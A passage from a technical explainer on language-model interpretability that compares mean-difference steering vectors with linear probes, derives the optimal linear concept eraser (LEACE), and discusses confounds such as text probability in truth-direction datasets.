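The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection without improving steering. Training on both tasks at once produced the best single vector, so the mean difference isn't the strongest possible steering direction. None of the vectors steered as well as a simple request in the prompt.

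In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later argued that this benchmark had underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, steering came close to the 0.615 that the benchmark had reported for LoRA, a fine-tuning method. This supports the idea that many decoder vectors are good patterns with poor labels.

The filter did even worse in a comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that Gurgurov and colleagues tested 32 languages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a 0 to 100 score based on both whether the answer was in the right language and whether it was relevant. The mean difference scored 84.5, a linear probe 48.6 and linear discriminant analysis 23.6. Here the mean difference also beat an English instruction in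 the prompt, which scored 67.7.

### Between the filter and the pattern

These comparisons test only the two ends of a range. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined the directions in between, using

w_λ ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where C is the covariance within the classes. As in ridge regression, a large λ gives the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare pushes fairly, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

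Detection was best when λ was about equal to the average variance of the activations, which shrinks the covariance halfway towards a multiple of the identity. The detection score at that value was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was for both concepts in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

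For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction was 27% to 56% more effective. But the sentiment probing and steering used different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, while the best probe and the best steering direction remained different. They could also predict where steering would work best by assuming that a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. This is the best evidence so far that later layers don't read these concepts with the probe's filter.

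The mean difference was a much weaker detector here than in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. One possible reason is that the benchmark's 144 texts per concept are too few for a filter to learn the correlations that give it its advantage, as in the earlier comparison of discriminant analysis with a rule that ignores correlations. The benchmark's two groups of texts were also easy to tell apart, for reasons discussed below.

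Filters and patterns must also be converted differently when researchers move them to another model. Suppose a matrix M approximately converts the activations of model A into those of model B, and N converts them back. A steering vector v is a change in the activations, so it becomes Mv. A probe with weights w has to give model B's activations x the same score it would give Nx. Since w·(Nx) = (Nᵀw)·x, its weights become Nᵀw. In tests by Sadeghi and Becker, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the detection performance above chance, while transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own mean differences. The probes' advantage is partly due to their near-perfect detection scores, which make losses harder to see.

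A mean difference can have the right direction on average and still summarize the individual differences poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors computed from pairs of contrasting examples. These vectors steered more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the average difference. If a concept moves the activations one way in some contexts and another way in others, the model x = a·y + noise doesn't describe it well, and no single vector will work in every context.

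### Erasing a concept

Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept from the activations rather than push the activations towards it, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activations. When the means are equal, each activation has zero covariance with the concept, so the pattern is zero.

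With all variables measured from their averages, we can achieve this for a two-class concept by reading a score g·x and subtracting that much of the pattern:

x′ = x − (g·x)·a

The covariance of x′ with the concept is proportional to a − (g·a)·a, which is zero for any g with g·a = 1. We can therefore choose the g that changes the activations least. The average squared change is the squared length of a times gᵀΣg, and the smallest value occurs at

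g = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

This is the filter, so the best linear eraser measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern. Belrose and colleagues show that no other linear method erases the concept with a smaller average squared change.

In the two-input example, the eraser turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂). It replaces x₁ with the noise we would expect there given x₂, which preserves as much of x₁ as possible while removing the class. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 if we set x₁ to zero. Removing the filter's direction would not erase the class, because the remaining data would lie along (2, −1), where a new classifier would still be right 90% of the time.

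Removing the component along a steering vector ignores the covariance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the best eraser reduces to this method when the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

Ignoring the covariance can make a concept look more important than it is. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A method that does not adjust for the covariance raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The cruder method also damaged other useful information, so a researcher using it would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

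Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier recognised men's and women's true professions at different rates, and the typical gap between those rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose again to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier to the erased representations. Making the average representation equal for men and women overall doesn't guarantee that it is equal within each profession, so the classifier could still treat male and female nurses differently. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over the whole population from erasure within each category of the task.

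It also warns that nonlinear predictors may still recover an erased concept. If an activation is always 0 for one class and equally often 1 or −1 for the other, its mean is zero for both classes, but its absolute value reveals the class. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could also recover the concept.

### Groups that differ in more than the concept

A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts. If texts with the concept also have g more of some other feature, whose pattern is b, the mean difference is

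μ₊ − μ₋ = 2a + g·b

The Alzheimer's map without age had the same problem. A probe trained on the same texts can also pick up the extra feature.

For true and false statements, the obvious extra feature is the probability of the text. In Marks and Tegmark's translation statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the larger model assigned to the text. They also computed a mean-difference vector from text that was neither true nor false but ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the smaller model, this vector scored 0.70 at making false translations look true, almost as high as the 0.77 for the vector computed from true and false statements about cities. Success in that test therefore can't show whether a vector represents truth or probability.

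To fix this, they added negated statements. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is still the likely ending, so the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities. Combining both kinds of statement makes g smaller, and the score of the mean difference rose from 0.77 to 0.85.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark has a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain a concept, and the model under test wrote the texts without it, so each mean difference may partly reflect differences between the two models' writing. A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914.

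Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction for "unknown", meaning questions that a model can't answer correctly. The model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of those questions. Steering towards "unknown" turned many uncertain wrong answers into refusals, but a direction that represented only declining to answer could have had the same effect.

Pairs that differ only in the concept avoid the problem, because g is then zero. Fel and colleagues, for example, showed the same birds on land and on water. Such pairs are harder to construct for truth, since changing whether a statement is true also changes its words or meaning. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so even their balanced data cannot be used to distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".
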